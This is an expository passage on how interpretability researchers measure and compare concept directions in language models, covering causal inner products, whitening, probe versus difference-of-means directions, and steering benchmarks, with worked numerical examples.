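If all four languages are equally similar, the coupling is 0, however similar they are. Suppose instead that Spanish and Portuguese have a cosine of 0.5 and every other pair has 0.2. The dot product of the two differences is then 0.3, each difference has a squared length of 1.6, and the coupling is 0.3 / 1.6, or 0.19. A coupling of this kind is therefore evidence that some pairs of languages are closer than others, but not that the languages are related.

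Spelling conventions also produce overlap. Directions involving German were coupled with a direction for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises its nouns. The direction between Dutch and Swedish was weaker than most, though still better than chance.

Marinov and colleagues also report that the four languages of each family form the corners of a tetrahedron. That alone is weak evidence, because almost any four points in a high-dimensional space do so. Their finding that similar languages lie closer together within the tetrahedron is more informative. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet and belong to two branches of Indo-European, so the near-right angles may not hold for languages with less even coverage in training.

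### Swapping Spanish for French

The direction for the word "Spanish" can differ from the direction for Spanish text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) changed the direction for the word in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked which kinds of behaviour changed as a result.

The directions come from a method called the Jacobian lens. Like a relation decoder, it starts from Jacobians, which here measure how a small change at one layer affects the final layer at the same and later tokens. Averaging these over 1,000 prompts and multiplying by the matrix that produces word scores gives one direction per vocabulary word at each layer. The direction for "Spanish" is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later.

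To swap two words, the experimenter writes the activation as

h = a × (Spanish direction) + b × (French direction) + rest

and exchanges a and b. If a is 3 and b is 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3. The rest, which is at right angles to both directions, stays the same.

The model read a passage in Spanish that never named its language, followed by a task. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at the tokens of the question:

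| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language | yes | yes |

For the last task, the passage contained a French sentence, which the model still detected. Across eight passages, answers to the first four tasks changed almost every time, while answers to the last two were largely unaffected. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks. A direction can therefore be equally readable in two tasks but affect the output in only one.

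Writing Spanish may still depend on some Spanish direction. The swap didn't change the passage's own activations, so the model could still continue from unaltered Spanish. The lens also captures only part of what the model represents. Its strongest directions together never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations, and *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes the lens as an imperfect approximation.

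The continuation probably relies on something closer to the difference of means for text language, which did change the words XLM-R predicted. An experimenter could check by measuring the cosine between that difference and the lens directions, then swapping each in turn on the same passages.

The change from peseta to franc links text language to currency, but it is unclear how. "Spanish" and "French" are also nationalities, so the swap may have changed the nationality in the question as well as the language.

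Gurnee and colleagues also did the reverse, changing a concept while the language stayed the same. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered "big" in Chinese, but the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, along with "Chinese". Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Dumas and colleagues achieved a similar result by replacing whole activations.

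The method is also available for smaller models with downloadable weights. According to Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page, swaps in these models easily overshoot, and getting the intended answer required changing fewer layers.

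## Measuring angles between concepts: the causal inner product and its tests

Marinov and colleagues used a weighted cosine when they found nearly right angles between pairs of languages. An ordinary cosine weights every axis of the space equally. Choosing different weights can make the same two directions look closely related or nearly opposite.

### How stretching an axis changes a coupling

Suppose a space has two axes, with the currency direction at (1, 1) and the nationality direction at (1, −1). Doubling or halving the first number of every vector changes the angle between them:

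| First axis | Currency | Nationality | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 90° |
| Doubled | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.6 | 53° |
| Halved | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | −0.6 | 127° |

A model could make identical predictions in all three cases. Its last step scores each vocabulary word by multiplying the final activation by that word's output vector, so an activation of (3, 2) and an output vector of (1, 1) give 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. If the first number doubles in every output vector and halves in every final activation, the score is still 1.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 5.

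*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) shows that this holds for any invertible linear change to the output vectors, as long as the final activations change to match. Training depends only on the resulting probabilities, so the training objective can't favor one version of the space, or one set of couplings, over another.

The training procedure may still favour some versions over others. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) trained a simplified next-word predictor on data built from yes-or-no concepts. Given enough dimensions, the concepts' directions were nearly at right angles as measured by the plain cosine, even when the concepts depended on one another. A plain cosine near zero could therefore be a by-product of training rather than a sign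 that two concepts are unrelated.

### Concepts that can vary independently

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if either can change without the other. Gender and language are causally separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian aren't, because no word can undergo both. Park and colleagues propose measuring angles with a causal inner product, which is any multiplication rule that puts every causally separable pair of concepts at right angles.

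The language of a text is probably separable from most topics, because translation changes the language without changing the topic. The steps from a country to its currency and to its nationality are not separable, because both start from the same word, such as "Peru", and no word names both Peruvian money and a Peruvian person. The theory therefore doesn't predict the coupling between these two steps, and a value far from zero wouldn't count against it.

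Finding a causal inner product directly would require directions for an impractical number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead rely on an assumption about words picked at random from the vocabulary. For example, learning that such a word is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In running text it might, if French texts were mostly about men. The assumption links the inner product to Σ, the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which describes how much these vectors vary along each axis and how their variation on different axes is related.

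One positive number per dimension remains free. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

The weighted cosine is then ⟨u, v⟩ / √(⟨u, u⟩ × ⟨v, v⟩).

In the example with the doubled axis, suppose the output vectors have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated. The inverse of Σ divides the first product by 4, so (2, 1) and (2, −1) give 4/4 − 1 = 0, a right angle. Without the doubling, the variance along the first axis is 1 and the result is 1/1 − 1, again 0. Any stretch of the output vectors changes Σ to match, so the weighted cosine stays the same. This is an advantage over the plain cosine whether or not the theory of causal separability is right.

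Whitening multiplies every output vector by Σ^(−1/2) so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. The plain cosine between two whitened vectors equals the weighted cosine between the original vectors.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the rule on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For each of 27 concepts, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of paired words, so the directions are differences of means over words. Most of the pairs came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set. Currency and nationality were not among the concepts, but four pairs of languages were:

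| Concept | Example pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | April, avril | 46 |
| French to German | ami, Freund | 35 |
| French to Spanish | année, año | 35 |
| German to Spanish | Arbeit, trabajo | 22 |
| Country to capital | Austria, Vienna | 15 |
| Lower case to capital letter | always, Always | 34 |

Every word had to be a single token. That left some noise, because a token such as the French "est" also begins English words like "estuary".

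A heat map of the absolute weighted cosines showed most pairs of concepts nearly at right angles. The larger values formed blocks of similar concepts, one for the ten verb concepts and another for the four language pairs. The direction for capital letters overlapped with three of the language pairs but not with French to Spanish, presumably because the two languages have similar rules for capitals.

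Most plain cosines were also close to zero, so the evidence for the weighting comes from a few differences. The direction from common to uncommon words had high plain cosines with many concepts that it should be separable from, and the weighting made them much smaller. English to French had low plain cosines with the other language pairs. The weighting increased the size of its cosines with the two pairs that include French and left its cosine with German to Spanish near zero. These weighted values are more believable because, if languages are equally far apart, "French minus English" and "German minus French" should have a cosine of −0.5, since French appears in both. In Gemma-2B, only the weighted cosines reflected meaning.

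*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives separate evidence that whitening is useful. Sparse autoencoders trained on output vectors learned no meaningful features without whitening.

Two other parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. The first is the set of couplings, because each concept had only 4 to 63 word pairs, and sampling noise in such small sets pulls couplings towards zero. The second is an intervention in which Park and colleagues added Σ⁻¹u to the final activation, where u was the direction from male to female. This made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but did not do the same for the capitalised "King". However, the change in log-odds between two words equals the strength of the addition times uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where v is the difference between the two words' output vectors, so at the final layer the intervention largely repeats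 the calculation behind the heat map. Marinov and colleagues found that similar additions changed word scores as expected but gave only limited control over the text their models wrote.

### Right angles from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening produces near-right angles between almost any concepts, including invented ones.

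Four words are enough to see why. Suppose that after whitening, the vectors for "king", "sandwich", "Tuesday" and "diamond" all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. Invent one concept that leads from "king" to "sandwich" and from "Tuesday" to "diamond", and another that leads from "king" to "Tuesday" and from "sandwich" to "diamond". In the order of the four words, the average steps are

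- (−½, ½, −½, ½)
- (−½, −½, ½, ½)

Their products add up to 0. The two concepts are therefore at right angles, and both are nonsense.

If a model had at least as many dimensions as vocabulary words, whitening could put all the word vectors at right angles to each other. Real models have far more words than dimensions, so whitening can only come close. But unrelated vectors in a large space are nearly perpendicular even without whitening, with a typical cosine of 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

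Most of the tests by Golechha and colleagues concern later work by Park's group on hierarchies. There the theory predicts a right angle between the direction for "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal". Golechha and colleagues reran that group's code with three changes:

- They replaced the animals with emotions. Joy appeared to be at right angles to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.
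- They used five nonsense categories, each with around a hundred unrelated words, and found similar right angles.
- They kept the real animal categories but replaced the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones. The right angles remained.

A member of Park's group replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the objection, that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a direction for joy. With both directions estimated, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the size expected by chance. Park's group also argued that joy and sadness are causally separable, because some texts make both words more likely, so the theory doesn't predict that they are opposites. Golechha and colleagues were still concerned about steering, because adding the reverse of a joy direction wouldn't produce sadness.

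The reply accepted that the original experiments had too few baselines and described two new ones. The first replaced the true parent category with a random one. If a parent p and an unrelated child c are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the cosine between p and c − p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. High dimension alone therefore doesn't make p perpendicular to c − p, and the measured cosines with random parents were far from zero.

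The second baseline shuffled the output vectors among the words. A child category might then contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent might contain those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles remained because the parent still contained everything in the child. When the experimenters estimated parent and child from separately drawn words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but not for the real ones.

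These baselines answer the objection fairly well for hierarchies, where chance and the theory predict different cosines. They don't help with two separable concepts, because chance and the theory both predict a cosine near zero. The heat map's many small values are therefore weak evidence for the causal inner product, and its few large ones are more informative. Marinov and colleagues accept this and base their conclusions on which language pairs are not at right angles.

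Shuffling can also test such departures. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) compared small trees of concepts with the geometry of word vectors. One control kept the same vectors, and so the same cosines, but shuffled which concept in the tree had which vector. An experimenter could likewise keep all the couplings for the eight languages that Marinov and colleagues studied and permute the languages' names. If the true names match known language similarities better than nearly all of the 40,320 possible orders, the pattern isn't just a few large couplings that happen to fit.

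Lengths may also separate real groups from invented ones. One reader repeated the nonsense test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary, and the random groups lay closer to the centre of the space than the animal groups did.

### Activations need a different weighting

Park and colleagues' formula multiplies directions made from output vectors. Most of the directions considered so far come from activations, and for these the weighting has to change. In Park and colleagues' theory, an output direction u corresponds to the activation direction Σ⁻¹u. Rewriting the formula in terms of two activation directions a and b gives

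⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ b

Nguyen and Leng (2025) use this version in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. They estimate a concept's direction by dividing each activation difference by its weighted length and adding up the results. Since the method needs only pairs of prompts, it can handle concepts that no pair of single tokens expresses, such as truthfulness. It also avoids the ambiguity of word pairs such as "king" and "queen", which differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as gender.

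At the final layer, the weighted cosine between two activation directions measures how similarly they change the model's word scores. Suppose we add the currency direction to the final activation and list how much the score of every word in the vocabulary changes, then do the same with the nationality direction. The weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two lists. A value near 1 means that the two directions promote and suppress the same words, even if their plain cosine is small.

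### A control with the same spectrum

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the weighting helps carry concepts from one language to another. The usual method finds the rotation that best matches a set of vectors in one language to their counterparts in the other. Acharya and colleagues whitened the vectors first, using a separate Σ for each language, and then undid the whitening in the other language.

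If this had helped, it could have been because the axes of Σ reflect how the model organises meaning, or because shrinking a few dominant axes helps, whichever axes they are. To tell these explanations apart, Acharya and colleagues built fake covariance matrices that kept the real spectrum (the list of variances along the matrix's own perpendicular axes) but replaced those axes with random ones.

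The earlier example shows what such a replacement can do. The real Σ has variances of 4 and 1 along the two axes. A fake Σ could have the same variances along the diagonals instead:

| Rule | Cosine of (2, 1) and (2, −1) |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 |
| Real Σ | 0 |
| Fake Σ with the same spectrum | 0.68 |

The experiment covered 68 combinations of 17 models and four language pairs (English–French, Spanish–German, French–German and French–Spanish). The real weighting beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time and the fake one beat it 51.0% of the time, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95). Leaving out English changed little, with 49.2% for the real weighting and 50.9% for the fake one.

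Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from damping the dominant axes, but a win rate near 50% suggests there was hardly any benefit. The result is evidence against using the weighting to transfer concepts, but it is less informative about whether the weighting gives meaningful angles.

Two details of the design may also have hidden an effect. Acharya and colleagues added 0.1 to every variance to keep the inversion stable. If 0.1 is large compared with the variances, the real and fake weightings are both close to no weighting. Their formula also whitens with the inverse of Σ, which suits output vectors. If the concept directions came from activations, the theory requires Σ itself, so the test applied the opposite correction.

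### Concepts in low-variance directions

While computing the spectra, Acharya and colleagues noticed that difference-of-means directions tend to have small components along the axes where the output vectors vary most. They measured this in final-layer activations for the 27 concepts used by Park and colleagues.

For each model, they ordered the axes of Σ from greatest variance to least. Going down the list, they tracked the cumulative shares of the total variance and of the direction's squared length. Plotting these shares against each other gives a curve, and the statistic is the signed area between that curve and the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. A negative value means that the direction lies mostly along low-variance axes.

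The value was negative in all 17 models, with a mean of −0.282, but most of this would also appear for random directions. For example, if two axes have variances of 4 and 1, a random direction has on average half its squared length on the first axis, which holds 80% of the variance. The concept directions were further towards the low-variance end than random directions in 13 of the 17 models, by an average of 0.082. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

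GPT-2 was not among the models, but a few others were small:

| Model | Concept directions | Random directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.356 | −0.161 | −0.195 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.216 | −0.170 | −0.046 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.282 | −0.172 | −0.110 |

Fifteen other concepts, including country to language and person to nationality, had almost the same mean (−0.278). Averaged over models, the value grew more negative with depth, from −0.009 at the embedding to −0.171 at the first layer and −0.295 halfway through, and was −0.277 at the end.

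Subtraction itself could produce the negative values, because paired words share their dominant components and these cancel. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with sparse-autoencoder features and linear probes, which involve no subtraction, and again got negative values. These checks are less convincing when compared with random directions, which gave −0.175 in Qwen2.5-3B, close to the −0.185 for probes.

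Directions made from output vectors behaved differently. In four models, word pairs that express a concept had a mean of about +0.07, compared with −0.10 for random word pairs. Couplings between output directions therefore depend on different parts of the space than couplings between difference-of-means directions.

The low-variance axes also have less influence on the output. Acharya and colleagues split each concept direction into its components along the top and bottom tenth of the axes, then added one or the other in the middle and later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the high-variance component raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 4.8%, and the low-variance component raised it by 1.8%. The high-variance component raised perplexity more in four of five models, although the researchers chose which strengths to count after running the tests. This fits the formula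 for activations, because a step along a high-variance axis changes the word scores more.

For plain cosines, the consequence is that a small component can matter a great deal to the output and hardly register in the coupling. Suppose the output vectors have a variance of 100 along the first of three axes and 1 along the others. Let currency be (0.1, 1, 0) and nationality (0.1, 0, 1):

| Weighting | Coupling |
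|---|---|
| None (plain cosine) | 0.01 |
| Σ, for activations | 0.50 |
| Σ⁻¹, applied by mistake | 0.0001 |

The two directions share only the first axis, which accounts for 1% of each direction's squared length but half of its effect on the word scores. The plain cosine makes currency and nationality look unrelated, although they raise and lower the scores of many of the same words.

This concerns the variance of the output vectors, which may differ from that of the activations. Activations that are spread unevenly can still inflate plain cosines. Acharya and colleagues did not measure the spectrum of the activations, so which effect is larger remains unknown.

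### What to report with a coupling

A study of coupling should report the plain cosine and, at the final layer, the weighted one. It must specify whether the directions come from output vectors, which are weighted by Σ⁻¹, or from activations, which are weighted by Σ. It should also report which words it used to compute Σ, whether it subtracted their mean, and how large a constant it added before inverting.

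Each of these cosines needs its own baseline, computed from made-up concepts with the same number of texts or word pairs as the real ones. The made-up sets should also overlap as much as the real sets do, so if the language and nationality sets share words like "French", their random counterparts should share just as many. Replacing Σ with a fake one that has the same spectrum but different axes tests whether the particular axes matter. If the coupling between currency and nationality is 0.4 with the real Σ and about 0.4 with most fake ones, the weighting gives no evidence that the model's particular axes matter.

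A report of the coupling should also give split-half agreement, measured with the same inner product. Weighting changes how much the noise on each axis counts, so a direction that looks stable under the plain cosine may be less stable under the weighted one.

For the proposed experiment on language, currency and nationality in GPT-2 small, the weighting is justified at only one of the 13 depths, the final layer. The theory concerns the final activation and the output vectors, and Park and colleagues leave its extension to earlier layers as an open problem. At the other twelve depths, the experimenter would have to rely on plain cosines and shuffled labels. Even at the final layer, plain cosines may be less trustworthy in GPT-2 small than they were in LLaMA-2. GPT-2, like Gemma-2B, uses the same vectors to represent input words and to score output words, and Park and colleagues suggest this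 sharing may be why plain cosines failed in Gemma-2B.

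## When two methods find different directions for the same concept

Two estimation methods can find different directions for the same concept, even when the model, the layer and the texts stay the same. In GPT-2 XL, two methods for finding gender gave directions 53 degrees apart. This differs from the effect of choosing another inner product, which changes the angle between two directions that an experimenter already has.

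### Two gender directions in GPT-2 XL

The experiment tested whether removing gender from the model's activations changed its output. It used sentences about men and sentences about women, with activations taken between layers 23 and 24 of 48.

One method trains a linear probe to separate the two groups and treats the probe's weights as the gender direction. It then sets every activation's component along this direction to the median. This is one round of iterative nullspace projection, which normally repeats the process by training another probe on what remains.

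The other method, RLACE, is adversarial. It trains a direction u together with a probe that receives activations after their component along u has been removed. Training adjusts the probe to classify these activations as well as possible, and u to make the probe fail. The result is the direction whose removal makes gender hardest to predict, whereas the simpler method uses the weights of a probe that predicts gender well.

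| | Trained probe | Adversarial projection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a new probe after the removal (95% before) | 90% | about 50% |
| Effect on the model's text | tiny | sometimes "she" where "he" fits better |

The two directions had a cosine of about 0.6. The simpler method needed more than five directions to affect GPT-2 XL's use of gender, but the adversarial method found a single direction with a clear effect. An experimenter who tried only the simpler method might conclude that the model spreads gender over many dimensions.

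The same gap appeared for the political left and right, and for gender in GPT-Neo-125M, a small transformer. It also appeared in static word vectors, so it isn't limited to transformers. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing the adversarial direction made the model worse on all topics, so a large effect on the output doesn't show that a direction is specific to gender.

### Clean separation or large difference

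The most likely explanation is that a probe tends to find a direction along which the groups overlap little, even if their averages are close together, while the adversarial method tends to find one along which the averages are far apart.

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and the difference of means between women and men is (3, 1). Within each group, the two numbers are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1. If both groups follow bell curves, the best linear probe divides each entry of the difference by that entry's variance. This gives (3/9, 1/1), which points along (1, 3).

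| Direction | Gap between the averages | Spread within a group | Gap divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (3, 1) | 3.16 | 2.86 | 1.10 |
| Probe, (1, 3) | 1.90 | 1.34 | 1.41 |

The probe direction separates the groups more cleanly, although the gap between them is smaller along it. The cosine between the two directions is (3×1 + 1×3)/10 = 0.6, the same as in GPT-2 XL.

Removing the probe direction leaves a difference of (2.4, −0.8) between the averages, which has 80% of the original length. A new probe can use this remaining difference, and so can the rest of the model. Removing the difference-of-means direction leaves no difference between the averages.

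Another proposed explanation is that the probe's weights mostly reflect a few borderline sentences. When two groups are almost perfectly separable, many weightings separate them, and the borderline cases determine which one training selects. But penalising large weights made no difference in this experiment, which counts against that explanation. A model may also represent gender several times, because gender has many correlates, such as names and occupations. That could explain why the simpler method needs several rounds, but not why removing one adversarial direction reduces a probe's accuracy to chance.

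Fabien, writing for SaferAI, tried the methods on harder sentences in GPT-J. The directions came from simple pairs such as "She took" and "He took", which lead to "her" and "his". Fabien then swapped the component along a direction between two sentences, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". If that component carries all the gender information, swapping it should also swap the model's preference for "pink" or "blue".

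Ordinary probes failed this test, doing almost as badly as the direction between the output vectors for "he" and "she". Among the existing methods, only RLACE generalised to the harder sentences, and to some extent to French ones. But ordinary probes did better in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-J, so the gap between the methods varies between models. Repeated runs of RLACE had also given different results in earlier experiments.

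### Where a model stores a feature and how it reads it

A more general reason for the disagreement is that storing a feature and reading it involve different vectors. In the sum that defines the linear representation hypothesis, each feature i adds a storage vector a(i) to the activation. A linear reader multiplies the activation by a reading vector b(i). To recover feature i without interference, b(i) must satisfy two conditions:

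b(i) · a(i) = 1, and b(i) · a(j) ≈ 0 for every other feature j

Garg and colleagues point out that these conditions concern only products between a reading vector and a storage vector. Two storage vectors can overlap heavily, and so can two reading vectors.

Suppose a model stores currency along (3, 1) and nationality along (3, −1). A reader of currency has to be at right angles to (3, −1), so it must point along (1, 3). Its cosine with the currency storage vector is 0.6. The reader of nationality points along (1, −3). Replacing the 3 with a larger number gives more extreme cases:

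| Currency storage | Currency reading | Cosine of storage and reading | Coupling of the two storage vectors | Coupling of the two reading vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| (9, 1) | (1, 9) | 0.22 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| (19, 1) | (1, 19) | 0.10 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In the last row, the model stores and reads currency along directions 84 degrees apart, yet still reads it exactly. The two concepts have storage vectors that point in almost the same direction and reading vectors that point in almost opposite directions. Differences of means estimate storage vectors if the contrast sets are well balanced, while trained probes tend towards reading vectors. Couplings measured with one method are therefore not comparable with those measured with the other.

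Garg and colleagues prove that such arrangements are possible for many features at once without substantially more dimensions than their theory already requires. However, the arrangement makes readings less precise. If a storage vector has length 1 and its cosine with the reading vector is 0.10, the reading vector must have a length of about 10 for their dot product to be 1. It then magnifies noise along its direction tenfold. Another result limits how unusual the geometry can be when the vectors have a maximum length. Noise and limited precision probably keep real models away from the extreme cases, but the theorem doesn't establish how far.

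Reading features linearly also takes more width than storing them. If at most k features are active at once, the width needed to recover them grows roughly with k when the decoder can be nonlinear, but roughly with k² when it must be linear. A model could therefore store a feature as a direction that no linear probe recovers accurately.

### Sentiment in small models

The methods don't always disagree much. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used five methods to find a direction from negative to positive sentiment. The contrast set consisted of film reviews built from one template, with adjectives such as "incredible" or "horrible". Besides the difference of means, logistic regression and the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation), they tried two methods:

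- K-means splits the activations into two clusters without using the labels, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's.

- Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that swapping the component along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

They compared the directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small and tested interventions in Pythia-1.4B. Each intervention replaced the component along the direction with its value from a review of the opposite sentiment. The last two columns show how often this reversed the model's preference between a positive and a negative answer, at the best layer for each method.

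| Method | Cosine with the difference of means, GPT-2 small | Reversals on template reviews, Pythia-1.4B | Reversals on real reviews, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1 | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.991 | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Principal component | 0.946 | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.869 | 100% | 53.5% |
| K-means | 0.831 | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random direction | 0.005 | 0% | 0.6% |

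Tigges and colleagues read the high cosines as a sign that all five methods approximate one underlying direction. The remaining differences seem to matter for interventions, though. On real reviews, the direction from distributed alignment search reversed the answer about three times as often as the difference of means. Its training optimised the effect on the output for the template reviews, which gave it an advantage there, but the training did not include the real reviews. Using two or three dimensions instead of one lowered its reversal rate on the real reviews from 53.5% to 49.0% and 39.4%, respectively.

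Averages and logistic regression may agree so closely here (0.991, against 0.6 in the gender experiment) because of the data, the training or both. The reviews varied little apart from the sentiment words, so a probe had less interference to avoid. When logistic regression starts from zero weights and the groups are equal in size, its first training step is exactly along the difference between the groups' averages. The probe will stay close to that direction if training barely changes it afterwards, or if a strong penalty keeps its weights small. Nobody has tested which reason applies here.

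Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.991 can still perform differently. Tigges and colleagues took the words from ordinary web text with the most extreme scores along each direction in GPT-2 small, and had GPT-4 judge their sentiment. The sign of the score matched GPT-4's judgment 89% of the time for logistic regression and 80% for the difference of means. When two directions are 8 degrees apart, each has a component perpendicular to the other that is about 13% of its length. If the standard deviation of activations is ten times as large along that perpendicular component as along sentiment, the component accounts for more than half the variance in the score.

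### Why averages are the cautious choice for editing

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that the difference of means is the safest direction to edit when nobody knows how the model reads a concept.

Let δ be the difference of means, and suppose a later part of the model computes a score for the concept as the dot product of the activation and unknown weights w. The average score is higher by w · δ for texts with the concept than for texts without it. If we measure errors with a convex loss, one whose curve bends upwards, such as the logistic regression loss, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at the group's average score. So if w · δ is zero or negative, the scores can't achieve a lower average loss than giving every text the same score.

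So any reader that does better than this must have a positive w · δ, and adding a positive multiple of δ to the activation must raise its reading. No other direction has this guarantee. In the gender example, δ is (3, 1) and the probe direction is (1, 3). A reader with weights (1, −1) picks up some gender information, since its w · δ is 3 − 1 = 2, but adding the probe direction changes its reading by 1 − 3 = −2, when the reading should rise.

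The same reasoning applies to removal. Once the two averages are equal, no linear reader can do better than a constant prediction under a convex loss. Removing one direction makes the averages equal only if that direction is δ, the difference of means. An ideal run of RLACE with a convex loss should therefore find δ, which fits the explanation that RLACE finds a large difference rather than a clean separation.

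The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The model reads the concept linearly at that layer. A nonlinear reader can still distinguish two groups with equal averages.
- The reader does better than a constant on the experimenter's own texts.
- The averages are exact, so sampling error weakens the guarantee.
- A convex loss is the right measure. Suppose nine texts with a concept have a reading of 1 and one has −9, while the texts without it have the opposite readings. Both averages are 0, but a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of the texts correctly.

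The argument also does not cover side effects. If an unbalanced contrast set has mixed another concept into δ, adding δ changes both concepts. A safe direction is also not necessarily a strong one, as the reversals on real film reviews illustrate.

Fabien's experience supports caution about stronger directions. He swapped the components along a direction between paired sentences, and used gradient descent to find the direction for which this best reproduced the other sentence's output. This method slightly outperformed RLACE in GPT-J at first, but it worked much less well in later experiments on web text with the names and pronouns swapped, where removing the difference of means still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also didn't consistently reduce bias on standard tests. Training a direction for its effect helped with sentiment in Pythia-1.4B but was less dependable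 for gender. The difference may be due to how closely the test text resembled the training text.

### How much a high probe score proves

A probe can score well without detecting the concept. In GPT-2 small, activations have 768 dimensions, and a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of up to 769 texts perfectly, including a random one. A difference of means can also fit random labels closely. If 100 texts per group have random labels and their activations spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the difference of means still classifies about 97% of those texts correctly. On new texts, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

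Testing a probe on new texts doesn't show whether it has learned the concept or only the key words if the texts reuse those words. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task for this problem, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "yen" and "table" might both be 1, while "dollar" is 0. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed on new sentences only by recognising individual words.

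Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose a currency probe reaches 95% with last-word activations, and the control probe reaches 90%. The currency probe could then have achieved most of its score by memorising the names of currencies. If the control probe reaches 60%, memorising is a much less likely explanation. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the model lacks a concept of currency, because the currency probe might have found that concept without memorising anything.

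An untrained model is another useful control. Maruyama and Pace followed directions for seven kinds of harmful request through 39 stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B, which is much larger than GPT-2. Each direction was the difference in means between up to 1,000 harmful prompts and a fixed set of ordinary instructions. Their write-up is informal, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rule against AI-assisted text, so their results are weaker evidence than the others here.

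Each direction's score is the probability that a harmful prompt projects further along it than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores were already about 0.9 near the start of training, before the model had learned anything about harm. Even a network with random weights gives different words different vectors, which is enough to separate prompts with different vocabularies.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. The early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 and rose unevenly as training went on. Other tests took harmful prompts from outside datasets. When the harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones with only the harmful content replaced, the untrained model scored between 0.5 and 0.7. When the copies were also rephrased, high scores returned early in training. Apparently, the directions could separate prompts by sentence structure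 as well as vocabulary.

The couplings have the same weakness. Several kinds of harmful request, including violence and financial crime, already had similar directions in the untrained model, while the direction for privacy violations was less similar to the rest. Shared words and the shared set of harmless prompts probably each account for part of this pattern. A study of language, currency and nationality in GPT-2 small could also run the whole calculation on a copy with random weights, because couplings that appear in that copy cannot come from anything the model learned.

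### Detecting a concept and steering with it

A direction that detects a concept well may still be a poor tool for changing the model's text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared a range of methods for detecting concepts and for changing the text in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer, with 144 training texts for each concept, half of which expressed it.

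The detection test included difficult negatives, which are texts that use a related word in another sense. For the British pound, one might mention a pound of flour. In the steering test, the experimenters added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model answered an instruction. A language model gave the response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

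Differences of means were among the best methods for detection. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than differences of means on both tasks, even though the list of concepts came from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. Inaccurate descriptions could explain part of that result.

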